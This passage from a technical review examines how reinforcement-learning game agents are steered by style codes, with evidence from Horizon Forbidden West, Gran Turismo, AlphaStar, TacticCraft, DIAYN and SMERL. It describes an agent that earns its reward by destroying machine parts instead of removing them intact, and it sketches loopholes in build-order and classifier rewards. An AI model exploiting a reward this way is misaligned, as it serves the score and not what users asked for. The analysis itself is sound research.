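That baseline is a weak comparison. It seems to be the agent trained without style rewards, so it would have had no reason to adopt any of the poses. A better control would keep the style rewards but hide the code. Such an agent could succeed on a third of the requests by always holding one pose, or on half by always taking short steps. The conditioned agent's 95% is far above both, so its actions very probably depend on the code, but the margin is smaller than it was over the baseline's 0% and 5%.

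### What the specialists reveal

When a score on the diagonal is low, the specialists that Capobianco and colleagues trained on single styles help show whether the policy is ignoring its code or is unable to play the style. They chose three of the five styles for their low win rates and two for their low adherence.

| Style | Adherence, shared policy | Adherence, specialist | Wins, shared policy | Wins, specialist |
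|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear | 0.90 | 0.92 | 83% | 86% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 92% | 95% |
| Icestorm Boltblaster (a weapon) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 91% |
| Shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 99% | 71% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 96% | 65% |

For the first three styles, the shared policy loses very little by learning everything at once. With Shock, it seems to partly neglect the instruction. The specialist adheres more closely, while the shared policy deals more than half of its damage outside the stunned state and wins almost as often as it does by default. It may be following the order only to the extent that this doesn't interfere with its usual way of winning.

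The rewards give this reading some support. At the top weight, each point of damage to a stunned machine earns a reward of 3. Falling from 99% to 71% wins adds at most 140 per battle in penalties for dying, which 47 points of such damage would offset. If the specialist does deal several hundred more points of it, the shared policy gets less reward than it could, and its play can't be a sensible trade-off between style and safety.

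But the higher score may not mean more damage to stunned machines. An agent that deals 2,500 points of damage, 1,025 of them to a stunned machine, scores 0.41. An agent that deals 1,500 points before dying, 840 of them to a stunned machine, scores 0.56. Since the specialist loses far more often, some of its advantage could come from fights cut short by its death. The shared policy also switches weapons when the user asks for shock. It deals most of its damage with a gauntlet that can fire shock ammunition and hardly uses the Skykiller, which would be unlikely if it ignored its orders.

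The scores are low partly because the agent must first stun a machine, and ten of the 19 machines also resist shock. Both factors apply equally to the specialist, so they help to explain why neither agent comes near 1.00 but not why one scores higher than the other. Capobianco and colleagues suggest an explanation for the win rates: learning the other styles gives the shared policy better internal representations and more varied experience. A specialist that has practised only shock may simply be worse at fighting. Publishing the damage to stunned machines in points, separately for each machine, would largely settle the matter.

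### What a report of steerability should contain

Anyone who claims that a policy is steerable should at least publish the full table of requested against exhibited behaviour, with a row for the default code and the win rate for each request. An average adherence score is not enough, because high scores on a few easy styles can hide one that the policy ignores. The report should also define each measure of behaviour and give the weight at which the researchers tested it, the number of episodes, and the spread across separately trained policies. At least one measure should be independent of the training reward.

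Measuring adherence also requires a control that cannot use the code. The easiest is to run the same policy with the codes shuffled, so that it receives one request and researchers score it against another. Where adherence is low, a specialist trained on that style gives some idea of how much was possible, provided that the report gives amounts as well as proportions. The action test is most useful for finding the states in which the policy stops responding to the code. These tests cover only one request held for a whole episode. Capobianco and colleagues ran separate tests for two styles at once and for changes of style during a fight.

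## Does rewarding obedience to the code work, and what does it cost?

A conditioning reward can make a policy follow its code, as the table of requested and exhibited styles in Horizon Forbidden West shows. Some styles barely reduce the agent's win rate, but the spear-fighting style can reduce it by more than half. The results depend heavily on how the designer scores obedience, because training maximises that score even where it differs from what the user meant.

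### Three ways to score obedience

Designers add the conditioning reward, r_style, to the task reward. One common choice is a weighted sum:

r_style(s, a, z) = z₁ r₁(s, a) + z₂ r₂(s, a) + … + z_N r_N(s, a)

Each r_i scores one behaviour, such as damage with the spear, and the code supplies the weights. The user in effect decides how much winning the agent should give up for a little more of the behaviour. Negative weights can have surprising effects. Capobianco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a single agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7, with an adjustable penalty for tyre wear. With a negative weight, which turns the penalty into a bonus, the agent learned to drift, sliding the car through corners.

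Another choice is to penalise the distance between the measured behaviour b and a target:

r_style = −k · d(b, z)

The simulated humanoid's code sets a target step length between 0.3 and 0.65 metres. A target discourages overshooting, whereas under a positive weight more of the behaviour always earns more reward. A code can also set a threshold, as in Gran Turismo, where two numbers set the size of a zone around each opponent in which the car is penalised, which changes how aggressive the driving looks.

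If the command names a place g, such as a square on a battle map, the designer can reward progress towards it:

r_style at step t = k [ d(s_t, g) − d(s_{t+1}, g) ]

Without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel and the total is k [ d(s₀, g) − d(s_T, g) ]. A player who starts 30 metres away and finishes 5 metres away earns 25k by any route. The distances cancel only if the designer penalizes retreat as well as rewarding progress. Otherwise, the player can earn reward indefinitely by moving back and forth. Even with the penalty, staying put earns nothing, so "hold this position" needs a further reward.

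### How AlphaStar learned to follow human plans

AlphaStar is the best-known early system with a distance-based conditioning reward. It plays StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds a base and an army. It has three main agents, one for each of the game's races.

Vinyals and colleagues started with 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22% of the human ranking. From each game they extracted z, the opening build order and a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present at any point. They trained a policy for each race to predict the human player's next action from the state and z, blanking z in some of the training. The policies therefore had some practice at following plans before reinforcement learning began.

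In the second stage, each agent earned 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. The researchers drew z at random from the human data and added "pseudo-rewards" for matching it. For the build order, they used the edit distance, which is the smallest number of changes that turns one list into another. Suppose z lists a hatchery, a spawning pool, an extractor and a roach warren, in that order, and the agent produces an overlord, a hatchery, a pool and an extractor. Comparing the lists position by position gives four errors out of four. The usual edit distance is only 2 (delete the overlord and add the roach warren at the end), so the agent loses little for a plan that is one step late.

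For the rest of z, they used the Hamming distance, the number of entries on which two lists differ. Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%, which lowers the average bonus, as calculated earlier. Each also had its own value function, so the agent estimated its chance of winning separately from how well it would match the plan.

Simplified experiments, on one map and with one of the game's three races, show how much the human data contributed. The scores are Elo ratings, in which a bigger gap between two players means a more one-sided match. A bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

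| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 |

Adding z raised the rating by 140 points, which corresponds to winning very roughly 60% of games against the version without it, so rewarding obedience in training can make an agent stronger. Vinyals and colleagues use aircraft to explain why. An agent that already fights well on the ground will lose more often when it first builds aircraft, because it uses them badly, so trial and error alone leads it back to ground fighting. A reward for following a human plan that includes aircraft keeps it practising until it can use them.

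These ratings, however, measure the agent's strength, not how closely it followed z. Vinyals and colleagues obtained AlphaStar's most famous result, a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players, by testing the unconditional policy, which was free to choose its own strategy. To check how robust the main agents were, they also trained agents on 17 hand-picked strategies with z fixed, including one that attacks early with cannons. This suggests that they trusted z to produce a particular kind of opponent. It is weak evidence about whether agents obey a changing code, since an agent that trains with only one z can learn that strategy without reading z.

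They add that choosing the statistics for z required knowledge of the game. A designer of a football team could copy the method, but would first have to decide what corresponds to a build order in football.

### What a smaller copy found

TStarBot-X, the open reproduction by Han and colleagues, kept the edit distance and the 25% schedule for its main agent. For units, effects and upgrades, it replaced the Hamming distance with the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists. The two distances are equal for lists of zeros and ones, but with counts the Manhattan distance penalizes a shortfall of ten units more than a shortfall of one. The build order and these three lists give four conditioning rewards. If each is independently active in 25% of games, about 32% of games (0.75⁴) have no active conditioning reward.

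The reproduction generated training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed, and its first version narrowed to one of two early attacks. Han and colleagues restored variety mainly by changing the opponents. They fine-tuned the imitation policy on six sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or tactic, and trained sparring partners from the results. These played more varied strategies, and the main agent became stronger. At this scale, the pseudo-rewards alone did not keep play varied. It is hard to say whether stronger pseudo-rewards would have, because the paper describes the sparring partners' rewards inconsistently. In one passage they receive only the reward for winning, while in another they also receive conditioning rewards, most of them always active.

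Their imitation policy beat a built-in opponent in 90% of games, both with z blank and with z drawn from 174 human plans. This could mean that obeying z does not lower the win rate, or that the policy ignored z. After reinforcement learning, the agent won 35 of 36 games against four highly ranked humans. Its z was blank half the time and otherwise came from its 25 best plans. One opponent remarked on its diverse strategies across matches, which is some evidence that the code had an effect. However, the researchers had already excluded the weaker plans, which would lower the win rate most if the agent followed them.

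Han and colleagues also examined AlphaStar's published games against humans. In all its matches as the Zerg race against other Zerg players, it built only four types of unit. They take this as a sign that variety is hard to maintain. But AlphaStar played those games without a code, so it may have been able to play other strategies on request.

### Reading the price of obedience

The best evidence on how much rewarding adherence lowers the win rate comes from Capobianco and colleagues. They took one trained policy in Horizon Forbidden West, increased the weight on each of six styles in equal steps, and plotted the win rate against adherence. The fall in win rate from close to 1.0 to 0.4 for spear fighting comes from one of these curves.

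The figure of 0.4 is much lower than the 83% of fights that the same style won in the main test, at about 95% of its maximum weight, possibly because the curve comes from harder fights. Win rates do depend on the opponent, as the agent won 75% of its fights against the Thunderjaw but 93% against the Specter Prime, although both are among the toughest machines. A user therefore needs a curve measured against the opponents that the agent will face.

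A player who insists on winning at least 80% of fights can choose the weight that gives the highest adherence while still meeting that limit. Another player may only want the spear to do most of the damage, and should choose the lowest weight that achieves this. Neither has any reason to raise the weight beyond the point where adherence stops rising.

Equal steps on the dial need not give equal steps in behaviour, however. Suppose an agent has three ways to fight. It can hardly use the spear (adherence 0.1, wins 95%), use it for half the damage (0.5, 80%), or use it almost exclusively (0.9, 75%). If a win is worth 1 and the style reward is the weight w times adherence, the totals are

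0.95 + 0.1w, 0.80 + 0.5w and 0.75 + 0.9w.

Exclusive spear fighting overtakes the first option at w = 0.25. The half-and-half option would not overtake the first until w = 0.375, when exclusive spear fighting is already better than both, so no weight produces the half-and-half option. A player who gradually raises the weight sees no change until the agent suddenly switches to fighting only with the spear. A large enough penalty for any departure from 50% spear damage would solve this, which is one reason to prefer a target when users want a moderate amount of something.

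In Gran Turismo, the agent can save its tyres or fuel to drive up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but each lap is then 2–3 seconds slower. Capobianco and colleagues measured this with one car on one circuit. They sped up tyre wear and fuel use, and switched on only one of them at a time.

An order to save fuel slows every lap, but it can make the whole race faster if it avoids a long enough pit stop. Suppose a full tank lasts 10 laps at full speed and 16 laps with maximum saving, which adds 2.5 seconds a lap. Over a 16-lap race, saving fuel adds 40 seconds, so it is slower than making one 30-second stop but faster than making one 50-second stop. A 12-lap race needs only 20% more range than a full tank gives at full speed, so a lower reward weight may be enough. If the time lost rises in proportion to the extra range, saving fuel adds about 0.8 seconds a lap in this race, or 10 seconds in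 total, which is less than even the 30-second stop.

The designer also chooses the top setting. Capobianco and colleagues trained versions of the racing agent with different maximum penalties for wear and fuel use, and they warn that control is reliable only within the range of codes used in training. A user who wants more saving than the top setting provides will probably need a newly trained agent.

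### Earning the reward without the style

A higher weight also makes any loophole in the style reward more rewarding to exploit. The clearest example is the Horizon agent that blasted parts off machines because its reward counted destroyed parts as removed. Capobianco and colleagues call this a crude strategy. In a sense, the agent is obeying, but a player who wanted an intact canister gets a destroyed one.

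The obvious fix is to reward the agent only for parts it completes in full. But the agent fires more or less at random early in training, so it would get the reward less often then and might take much longer to learn the style.

Build-order rewards leave similar loopholes. If the list of units records only which ones appeared, a single flying unit satisfies an order for an air army. The first 20 items of a build order don't specify how to use them, so an agent can complete the list and then play the strategy it would have played anyway. These are possibilities inferred from how the rewards work, not reports of what AlphaStar did. A classifier trained to recognise the style from examples would avoid some hand-written definitions, but the agent might exploit the classifier's mistakes.

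### Freezing a strong policy

A designer can leave a strong policy unchanged and add a small controllable part, instead of retraining the whole policy with a new reward. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TacticCraft* with DI-Star, an open-source StarCraft II agent. They froze its network and attached small networks called adapters to each of its outputs, which choose the action type, units, target, location and timing. They trained only the adapters, using recorded human games and no further reinforcement learning.

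The code is a list of nine numbers that add up to 1. Eight correspond to tactics such as an early rush or a slow build-up on three bases, and the ninth is for unclassified play. Two language models labelled the training games by reading each game's build order and giving each category a probability.

An adapter converts the code's nine numbers into adjustments, which it adds to DI-Star's scores for the available actions. The paper describes the adapter as receiving the code but not the state of the game, so a given code would shift the scores by the same amount in every situation. An adjustment that triples the odds of building a certain unit would do so in the first minute and the twentieth, whether or not DI-Star is under attack. DI-Star would still have to determine all the timing, so the adapted agent may be unable to carry out a tactic that depends on doing something unusual at the right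 moment.

To protect DI-Star's skill, Ma and colleagues penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original policy and the adapted one:

L = E_s [ Σ_h α_h · KL( π_h(a | s) ‖ π′_h(a | s, z) ) ]

Here h runs over the outputs, π is DI-Star, π′ is DI-Star with adapters, and α_h sets the penalty for each output. The formula does not reward playing the requested tactic. L is lowest, at zero, when π′ equals π under every code, meaning the agent ignores the code completely, and the adapters start at exactly that point. The results show that they moved far from it, so training must have included something else. The published settings contain separate loss weights for the different outputs, which probably belong to a term for imitating the human games.

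The table gives the win rates against the game's built-in level-10 opponent after different numbers of training epochs.

| Penalty weights | 1,000 epochs | 5,000 epochs | 7,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 on every output | 80.65% | 31.25% | 14.29% |
| B: 0 to 10, with none on locations | 83% | 36% | 14% |
| C: 10 on every output except timing | 87% | 27% | 18% |
| D: 100 on every output | 89% | 34% | not given |

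After 1,000 epochs, policies trained with heavier penalties win more often, but the differences are small. If each whole-number percentage comes from 100 games, the gap between 83% and 89% could easily be chance. The figures for A may come from even fewer games, since 14.29% is one in seven. By 5,000 epochs, the policy with a hundred times A's penalty wins about as rarely as A. The penalty did not preserve DI-Star's strength, at least at the weights Ma and colleagues tried. According to an abstract of *TacticCraft* on the conference's website, the method preserves up to 95% of the original win rate, which can be true only of the early versions.

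Ma and colleagues interpret the decline as a trade-off for specialising in tactics, but the adapters may simply have damaged the policy. They report that later versions completely dominate earlier ones in direct matches, which would be evidence against damage, but they print no scores. One of their case studies suggests that the code does matter. At around 5,000 epochs, version C won 73% of test matches under a code mixing two tactics, compared with 27% in the general test. That gap would be surprising if the adapters made no use of the code. The paper gives no adherence score, but one would be easy to obtain by having the language models that labelled the human games label the agent's build orders too.

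### Does protecting strength also limit obedience?

A limit on divergence restricts how far any order can change the agent's decisions, but some orders need much less change than others. Suppose the limit is 0.03 bits per decision, measured as in the formula above, and the user orders a building that the original policy starts with a probability of 1% each time it could. The limit allows the adapted policy to raise this to about 4.5%. Over 50 such decisions, the chance of starting the building at least once rises from 40% to 90%.

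Now suppose the original policy attacks with a probability of 20% at each decision, and the user orders it not to attack for the next 50 decisions. The same limit lets the probability fall only to about 13%, so the adapted policy is almost certain to attack at least once. Full obedience is impossible under any finite limit of this kind, because the divergence becomes infinite if the adapted policy never takes an action that the original sometimes takes. A penalty like the one in *TacticCraft* sets no fixed limit, but it also prevents full obedience to such an order, because the penalty would be infinite.

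The answer also depends on which policy is the reference. DI-Star, as Ma and colleagues use it, doesn't receive the requested tactic, so an agent that stays close to it will play much as DI-Star usually does. AlphaStar's reference was an imitation policy that had learned to follow z. If the reference receives the same z as the agent, the penalty for departing from it discourages disobedience as well as bad play. That penalty came with a gain of 380 Elo points in the simplified experiments. It may also have improved obedience, but Elo ratings don't measure that.

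A reference policy that follows the code can still play poorly. Han and colleagues found that their imitation policy was too weak, and that tying the main agent to it slowed improvement. After 42 days of training, they added a penalty for diverging from a copy of the agent saved about 12 hours earlier, applied only in the first four minutes of each game. The agent then improved much faster. But if the agent gradually stops following its code, the next saved copy will follow it less as well, and the penalty will no longer pull the agent back toward the code.

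## Do diversity and mutual-information rewards make codes distinct?

A designer can also reward an agent for behaving differently under different codes, without defining a score for any particular style. A policy that ignores its code earns none of this reward, which discourages conditioning neglect. But any difference that a classifier can detect earns the reward, and the easiest one to produce may have nothing to do with strategy.

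### From mutual information to a reward

The aim is to raise I(Z; S), the mutual information between the code and the states that the agent reaches:

I(Z; S) = E[ log p(z | s) − log p(z) ]

Here p(z | s) is the probability that the agent is playing under code z, given that it has reached state s. Computing it exactly would mean knowing how often each code leads to each state, which is impractical in any large game. Designers therefore train a classifier q(z | s) to guess the code from the state. As Yang and colleagues show, one can add log q(z | s) to the formula and subtract it again:

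I(Z; S) = E[ log q(z | s) − log p(z) ] + E[ log p(z | s) − log q(z | s) ]

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's, averaged over states. It is never negative, so leaving it out gives the lower bound behind the classifier test described earlier:

I(Z; S) ≥ E[ log q(z | s) − log p(z) ]

This is called a variational bound because one can vary q to tighten it, and a better classifier brings it closer to the true value. The expression inside the average needs only one state and one code, so it can serve as a reward at every step:

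r_div(s, z) = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

With four equally likely codes, p(z) is 0.25. Using natural logarithms, the rewards are as follows.

| Probability that the classifier gives to the right code | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.92 |
| 0.25 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 1.00 | 1.39 |

The average reward is lower if the classifier is sometimes wrong. It is 0.95 if the classifier always gives one code a probability of 0.9, divides the rest equally among the others and is right 90% of the time. The maximum is log 4, about 1.39. When the classifier is right, raising its probability for the correct code from chance to 0.9 adds 1.28 to the reward, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only about 0.1. Once the classifier can recognise each code, the agent gains almost nothing by making the codes more different.

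### How DIAYN works

Work on this reward usually starts from DIAYN, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, also used a classifier, but applied it only to the final state of an episode. DIAYN applies its classifier to every state, which gives the agent more frequent feedback.

Training uses no task reward, and the agent keeps one randomly drawn code for the whole episode. After each step, the classifier predicts the code from the new state and the agent receives r_div. The algorithm then updates the policy to increase this reward and the classifier to predict the code more accurately. Both improve when the codes are easy to tell apart, so training avoids much of the instability of methods that train two networks with opposing goals.

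The classifier sees states and not actions, so the agent earns nothing for differences that an observer could not see, such as a firmer grip on a cup that doesn't move. DIAYN also rewards randomness in the agent's actions. The full objective simplifies to

F = I(Z; S) + H(A | S, Z)

The last term, the entropy of the actions under a given code, is meant to push the codes apart. An agent that acts randomly near the states another code visits will often stray into them, which makes its own code harder for the classifier to identify.

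The algorithm keeps p(z), the distribution from which it draws codes, uniform. Variational Intrinsic Control learns p(z) instead, and in Eysenbach and colleagues' comparison it soon drew only a handful of codes. It drew the more distinctive codes more often, so only those got enough training to improve.

DIAYN taught a simulated two-legged runner to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. At least one code solved each of several standard tasks, even though the agent had never received the task reward. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but none of its codes made it walk in a straight line. The reward does not guarantee that a user will find a particular behaviour among the codes, even a simple one.

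### A cheaper way to be different

The simplest way to use this reward in a game is to add it to the task reward with a weight β:

r = r_task + β r_div

In the football example, strategy A wins 60% of games and strategy B wins 45%. The team has two equally likely codes, and the designer averages r_div over each match, so the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, when the codes are perfectly recognisable. The goalkeeper can stand slightly to the left or right without affecting the result.

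| Behaviour under the two codes | Average chance of winning | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A under both, played identically | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A under one, B under the other | 0.525 | 0.525 + 0.69β |
| A under both, with the goalkeeper on different sides | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.69β |

If the bonus's weight, β, is above about 0.11, playing both strategies beats ignoring the code. But moving the goalkeeper beats playing both strategies at every value of β, because it earns the same bonus without losing any games.

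The team could still learn B if it happened to find B first. The classifier would then associate B with the second code, and playing A under that code would reduce the diversity reward. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, give a more general reason why the starting point matters. They prove that the classifier objective is a convex function of how often a policy visits each state. Training that maximises a convex function can get stuck at a local maximum, where the behaviours are less diverse than they could be. They add that in practice these local maxima may be nearly as good as the best one.

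Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives two similar examples. A robot might wave its arms in a different pattern under each code, and an agent at the centre of a circle might divide it into sectors and take one small step into the sector for its code. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that slight differences in state can make codes distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. They address this by rewarding random actions, which should help in the circle because random steps near the centre would carry the agent into other sectors. The reward would help less with the goalkeeper, who could stay on one side while the other players varied their passes.

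*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) provides some experimental evidence of the problem. Kayal and colleagues trained a single agent in small grid worlds, some with keys and doors, for 25 million frames on the DIAYN reward and then 15 million on the task reward. Its average return was lower than that of an agent trained on the task reward from the start. Maps of its movements show that it often stayed in corners or other easily recognised places. Kayal and colleagues suggest that its codes led to only slightly different states, with differences large enough for the classifier to tell the codes apart but of little use for the task.

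This comparison puts DIAYN at a disadvantage, because the other agent trained on the task reward for 40 million frames. With simple symbolic observations, the DIAYN agent also covered more of the map than the other agents in three of the four environments. So it did not always stay put, but visiting more places did not make it better at the task.

One remedy is to limit the classifier's input. Eysenbach and colleagues replace q(z | s) with q(z | f(s)), where f picks out chosen features of the state. For the four-legged robot, f was the position of its centre of mass, and this improved its results on a navigation task. A football designer could give the classifier only the height of the defensive line and the number of passes, so that moving the goalkeeper would earn no reward. The designer must then choose which features of play count, much as with a hand-written conditioning reward, but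 need not set a target for each code. For a team, the designer must also choose whether the input covers one player or all of them.

*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) uses a separate classifier and reward for each part of the robot's observation. This could stop the agent from earning the whole bonus through one easy signal, although it might then find a trivial signal in each part.

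A classifier that uses single states can also discourage strategies that end in the same place. For example, a robot can put a spoon in a mug by picking it up or by scooping it, with the same final state. Belikov proposes dividing the code into two parts. The classifier would predict one part from the early states and the other from the late ones, so codes that share the second part could reach the same result in different ways. In football, the first part might describe how the team plays and the second how the match ends. No experiment yet supports this proposal.

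### Why the bonus can discourage exploration

Yang and colleagues argue that adding the two rewards can also stop the agent from learning to win. In a familiar state that clearly identifies one of K codes, r_div is close to log K. In a state the agent has never visited, the classifier has no data on it, so they assume its prediction returns to p(z) and r_div falls to 0. Exploring therefore lowers r_div immediately, while any benefit for the task may come much later.

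With four codes and β = 0.1, an agent that leaves familiar states for 50 steps loses about 6.9 in diversity reward. If a win is worth 1, even a certain win would not make up for that loss. A smaller β would reduce the loss but also weaken the incentive to keep the codes distinct.

The agent may also learn behaviours that are distinct but useless. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot that reaches for a different wrong object under each code. The classifier identifies the code every time, even though the robot never completes the task.

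The argument about exploration assumes that the classifier is uncertain in new states, but real networks can be confident about unfamiliar inputs. The loss of diversity reward is also temporary, because the classifier learns to recognise the new states if the agent keeps visiting them. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' tests, the agent started in a corridor, where its codes overlapped, and learned to move to a large room where they could separate. The agent can therefore give up diversity reward for a while to earn more later. But the room offered more of the same frequent reward, which is easier to learn from than a rare win.

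### Diversity only among good strategies

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues' method, SMERL, adds the diversity reward only when the agent is already doing well. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, first train an ordinary agent and take its highest return as R*. They then train a strategy-conditioned policy with the reward

r = r_task + α r_div if the episode's return is at least R* − ε, and r = r_task otherwise.

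The tolerance ε sets how much return the agent may give up, and α sets the size of the diversity reward. An agent gets no diversity reward for reaching for the wrong objects in varied ways. It also gets none before it has learned the task, so exploring at that stage can't reduce its diversity reward.

To get policies that could cope with unexpected changes, Kumar and colleagues trained three simulated robots separately by reinforcement learning, with five codes each. They then added an obstacle, pushed a joint or disabled some motors, tried each code once and kept the best. Their method, SMERL, did at least as well as ordinary training for all three robots and all three kinds of change. Simply adding the task and diversity rewards gave less consistent results, although it beat SMERL when the walking robot's motors failed. These results come from three training runs per method. They measure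 return after a change, so they don't show whether a person would recognise the codes as distinct.

For the two-legged runner, the paper also reports the return under each code when a force acts on one joint. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Force | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 | Code 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
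| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |

Code 3 performed worst under training conditions but best at a force of 500, so a strategy that looks inferior in training can be worth keeping even if the designer only wants high returns.

SMERL's threshold works against users who want a weaker strategy. If the best win rate is 60% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, a code for B, which wins 45% of the time, gets no diversity reward, so the task reward alone pushes it towards A. Zahavy and colleagues set a similar limit as a proportion, so that every policy must achieve at least, for example, 90% of the best possible value. Here, 90% would mean a 54% win rate, and the designer would have to lower the requirement to 75% to admit B.

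A user may have good reasons to want B. A coach might need a practice opponent that keeps nearly all its players back to defend, and a game designer might want opponents that beginners can beat. Under a strict threshold, no code will produce B.

A looser threshold allows B but does not ensure that the team learns it, because the threshold limits only how many games the team may lose. A tolerance of 15 percentage points also allows A with one player standing idle, provided that the team still wins 45% of its games. If the classifier can recognise the idle player, this version of A earns as much diversity reward as B.

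Yang and colleagues' remedy is the training described earlier, in which a robot arm imitates sorted demonstrations and then learns from the task reward alone. They use mutual information only to sort the demonstrations, so the arm never receives a diversity reward that could discourage exploration. The trajectories were farther apart than those of a policy trained without codes, and the variance of their end positions was 1.17 rather than 0.09. The variance in the overall direction of movement barely changed, at 0.085 against 0.083.

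The more varied data also helped other robot models. Yang and colleagues used recordings from each policy to pretrain two large vision-language-action models, then trained them briefly on four sets of new tasks. With the varied recordings, average success rose from 13.5% to 16.5% for one model and from 9.4% to 16.7% for the other. But they did not compare their method with one that adds the two rewards, so these results do not show that the conflict they describe causes failures. Their codes also start from patterns in successful demonstrations, so a user who wants a losing strategy would again have trouble finding it.

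### Using a distance instead of a classifier

Since a classifier pays almost as much for a small recognisable difference as for a large one, some methods reward the size of the difference. In the version that *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) describes, a network φ maps each state to a point, and the code is a direction. The agent earns reward for moving in that direction:

r(s, s′, z) = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ d(s, s′)

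The distance d between two states limits how far apart their points can be, so a tiny movement cannot produce a large reward. The rewards over an episode add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, so larger movements can earn more, which makes the trivial solution much less attractive. If d is in metres and z has length 1, a goalkeeper who moves 1 metre can earn at most 1, while a defensive line that moves up 30 metres can earn up to 30.

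*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) gives the same reason for the change, that simple, static behaviours can satisfy a mutual-information objective. According to *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026), these methods replace mutual information with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Two codes that lead to neighbouring states are close together under this distance, even if a classifier never confuses them.

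The results depend on the choice of distance d. Physical distance suits a robot that should learn to walk to different places. METRA uses temporal distance, roughly the number of steps from one state to another, which also works with camera images. Neither is an obvious measure of strategy. A football team that presses as soon as it loses the ball may be only a second's run from one that drops back, but a coach would see two very different tactics. Other methods base the distance on language, which may be closer to the coach's view if the descriptions mention tactics.

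The sum over an episode creates another difficulty. A team that defends deep, breaks forward and returns to its starting positions earns zero, because only the first and last states count. Zahavy and colleagues' alternative avoids this by comparing the average features of long-run behaviour, known as successor features:

ψ(π) = E[ φ(s, a) ]

Here φ is a list of measured features, not a learned map. For a football team, ψ might contain the average height of the defensive line and the share of time spent pressing. The method adds policies one at a time and rewards each new policy if its ψ correlates little with those of the earlier policies. On simulated robots with a task such as standing or walking, it found visibly different ways of moving. Zahavy and colleagues report that comparing features explicitly was important for this. The football designer would still have to choose features that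 matter to a coach.

### Finding out what each code does

A diversity reward doesn't determine which code produces which behaviour, whether it uses a classifier or a distance. Swapping codes 1 and 2 throughout training leaves the reward unchanged. Four behaviours can be matched to four codes in 24 ways, so a new training run may assign them differently. A designer who retrains the team after the game changes will have to work out again what each code does.

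Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that people could choose among the learned behaviours. With four codes this is easy, but watching ten five-minute matches for each of 50 codes would take almost 42 hours. A name based on a few matches may also be wrong. A code that looks like "defend deep" against strong opponents might mean "stay close to the ball", which would look quite different against weak opponents.

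The classifier can do some of the searching. Given a demonstration with states s₁ to s_T, Eysenbach and colleagues choose the code that the classifier considers most likely to have produced it:

ẑ = argmax_z q(z | s₁) × q(z | s₂) × … × q(z | s_T)

A coach could show the system a recorded match instead of watching what the agent does with every code. In a test with the two-legged runner, this reproduced standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not a handstand. The system always returns a code, even if none fits, so the coach still needs to compare the agent's behaviour with the one requested.

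Designers can also try to make codes meaningful during training. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains codes to control chosen parts of the state with few side effects. A code that moves only the defensive line is easy to name, but tactics that depend on several parts of play at once may be hard to split into such codes. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) first trains an encoder on reference motions, then teaches the agent to imitate them while it discovers new ones. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses people's judgements to guide the search. The last two methods need people to supply motions or judgements, which is some of the work that a diversity reward was supposed to save.

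## What changes when a whole team shares the code?

So far, one program has controlled all five footballers and seen the whole pitch. In many team games, each player instead chooses its own action from what it can see. If o_i is what player i observes, the designer can give every player the same code or give each player its own:

π(a_i | o_i, z) or π(a_i | o_i, z_i)

One code for the whole team is easy to send, but each player has to work out its own part in the plan. If the code means "press high", a forward should run at the ball and a defender should move up behind, but a defender with a limited view may not know whether anyone is already pressing. With separate codes, a coach assigns the roles instead, but must see enough of the pitch to do so and must get a message to every player.

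Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) give a small example of what players cannot work out alone in *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition*. A team has one task, and its reward is the skill of the best player who attempts the task, plus 1, minus the number of players who attempt it. With two players of skill 5 and 3, the team earns 5 if only the better one acts, 3 if only the weaker one acts, 4 if both act and 1 if neither does. A fixed team can learn by trial and error who should act. If players come and go, the one with skill 3 cannot tell whether it is the best player present, and a shared order such as "somebody do the task" does not help.

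Some designs combine the two arrangements. Ibrahim and Fayad (2022), in *Hierarchical Strategies for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the value of each action as the sum of two terms. One depends on the player's own code, and the other is shared by all players and depends on codes for the relations between them. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) keeps one goal for the team but has teammates act in a fixed order, so later players can take earlier choices into account.

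### Leaving obedience to the others

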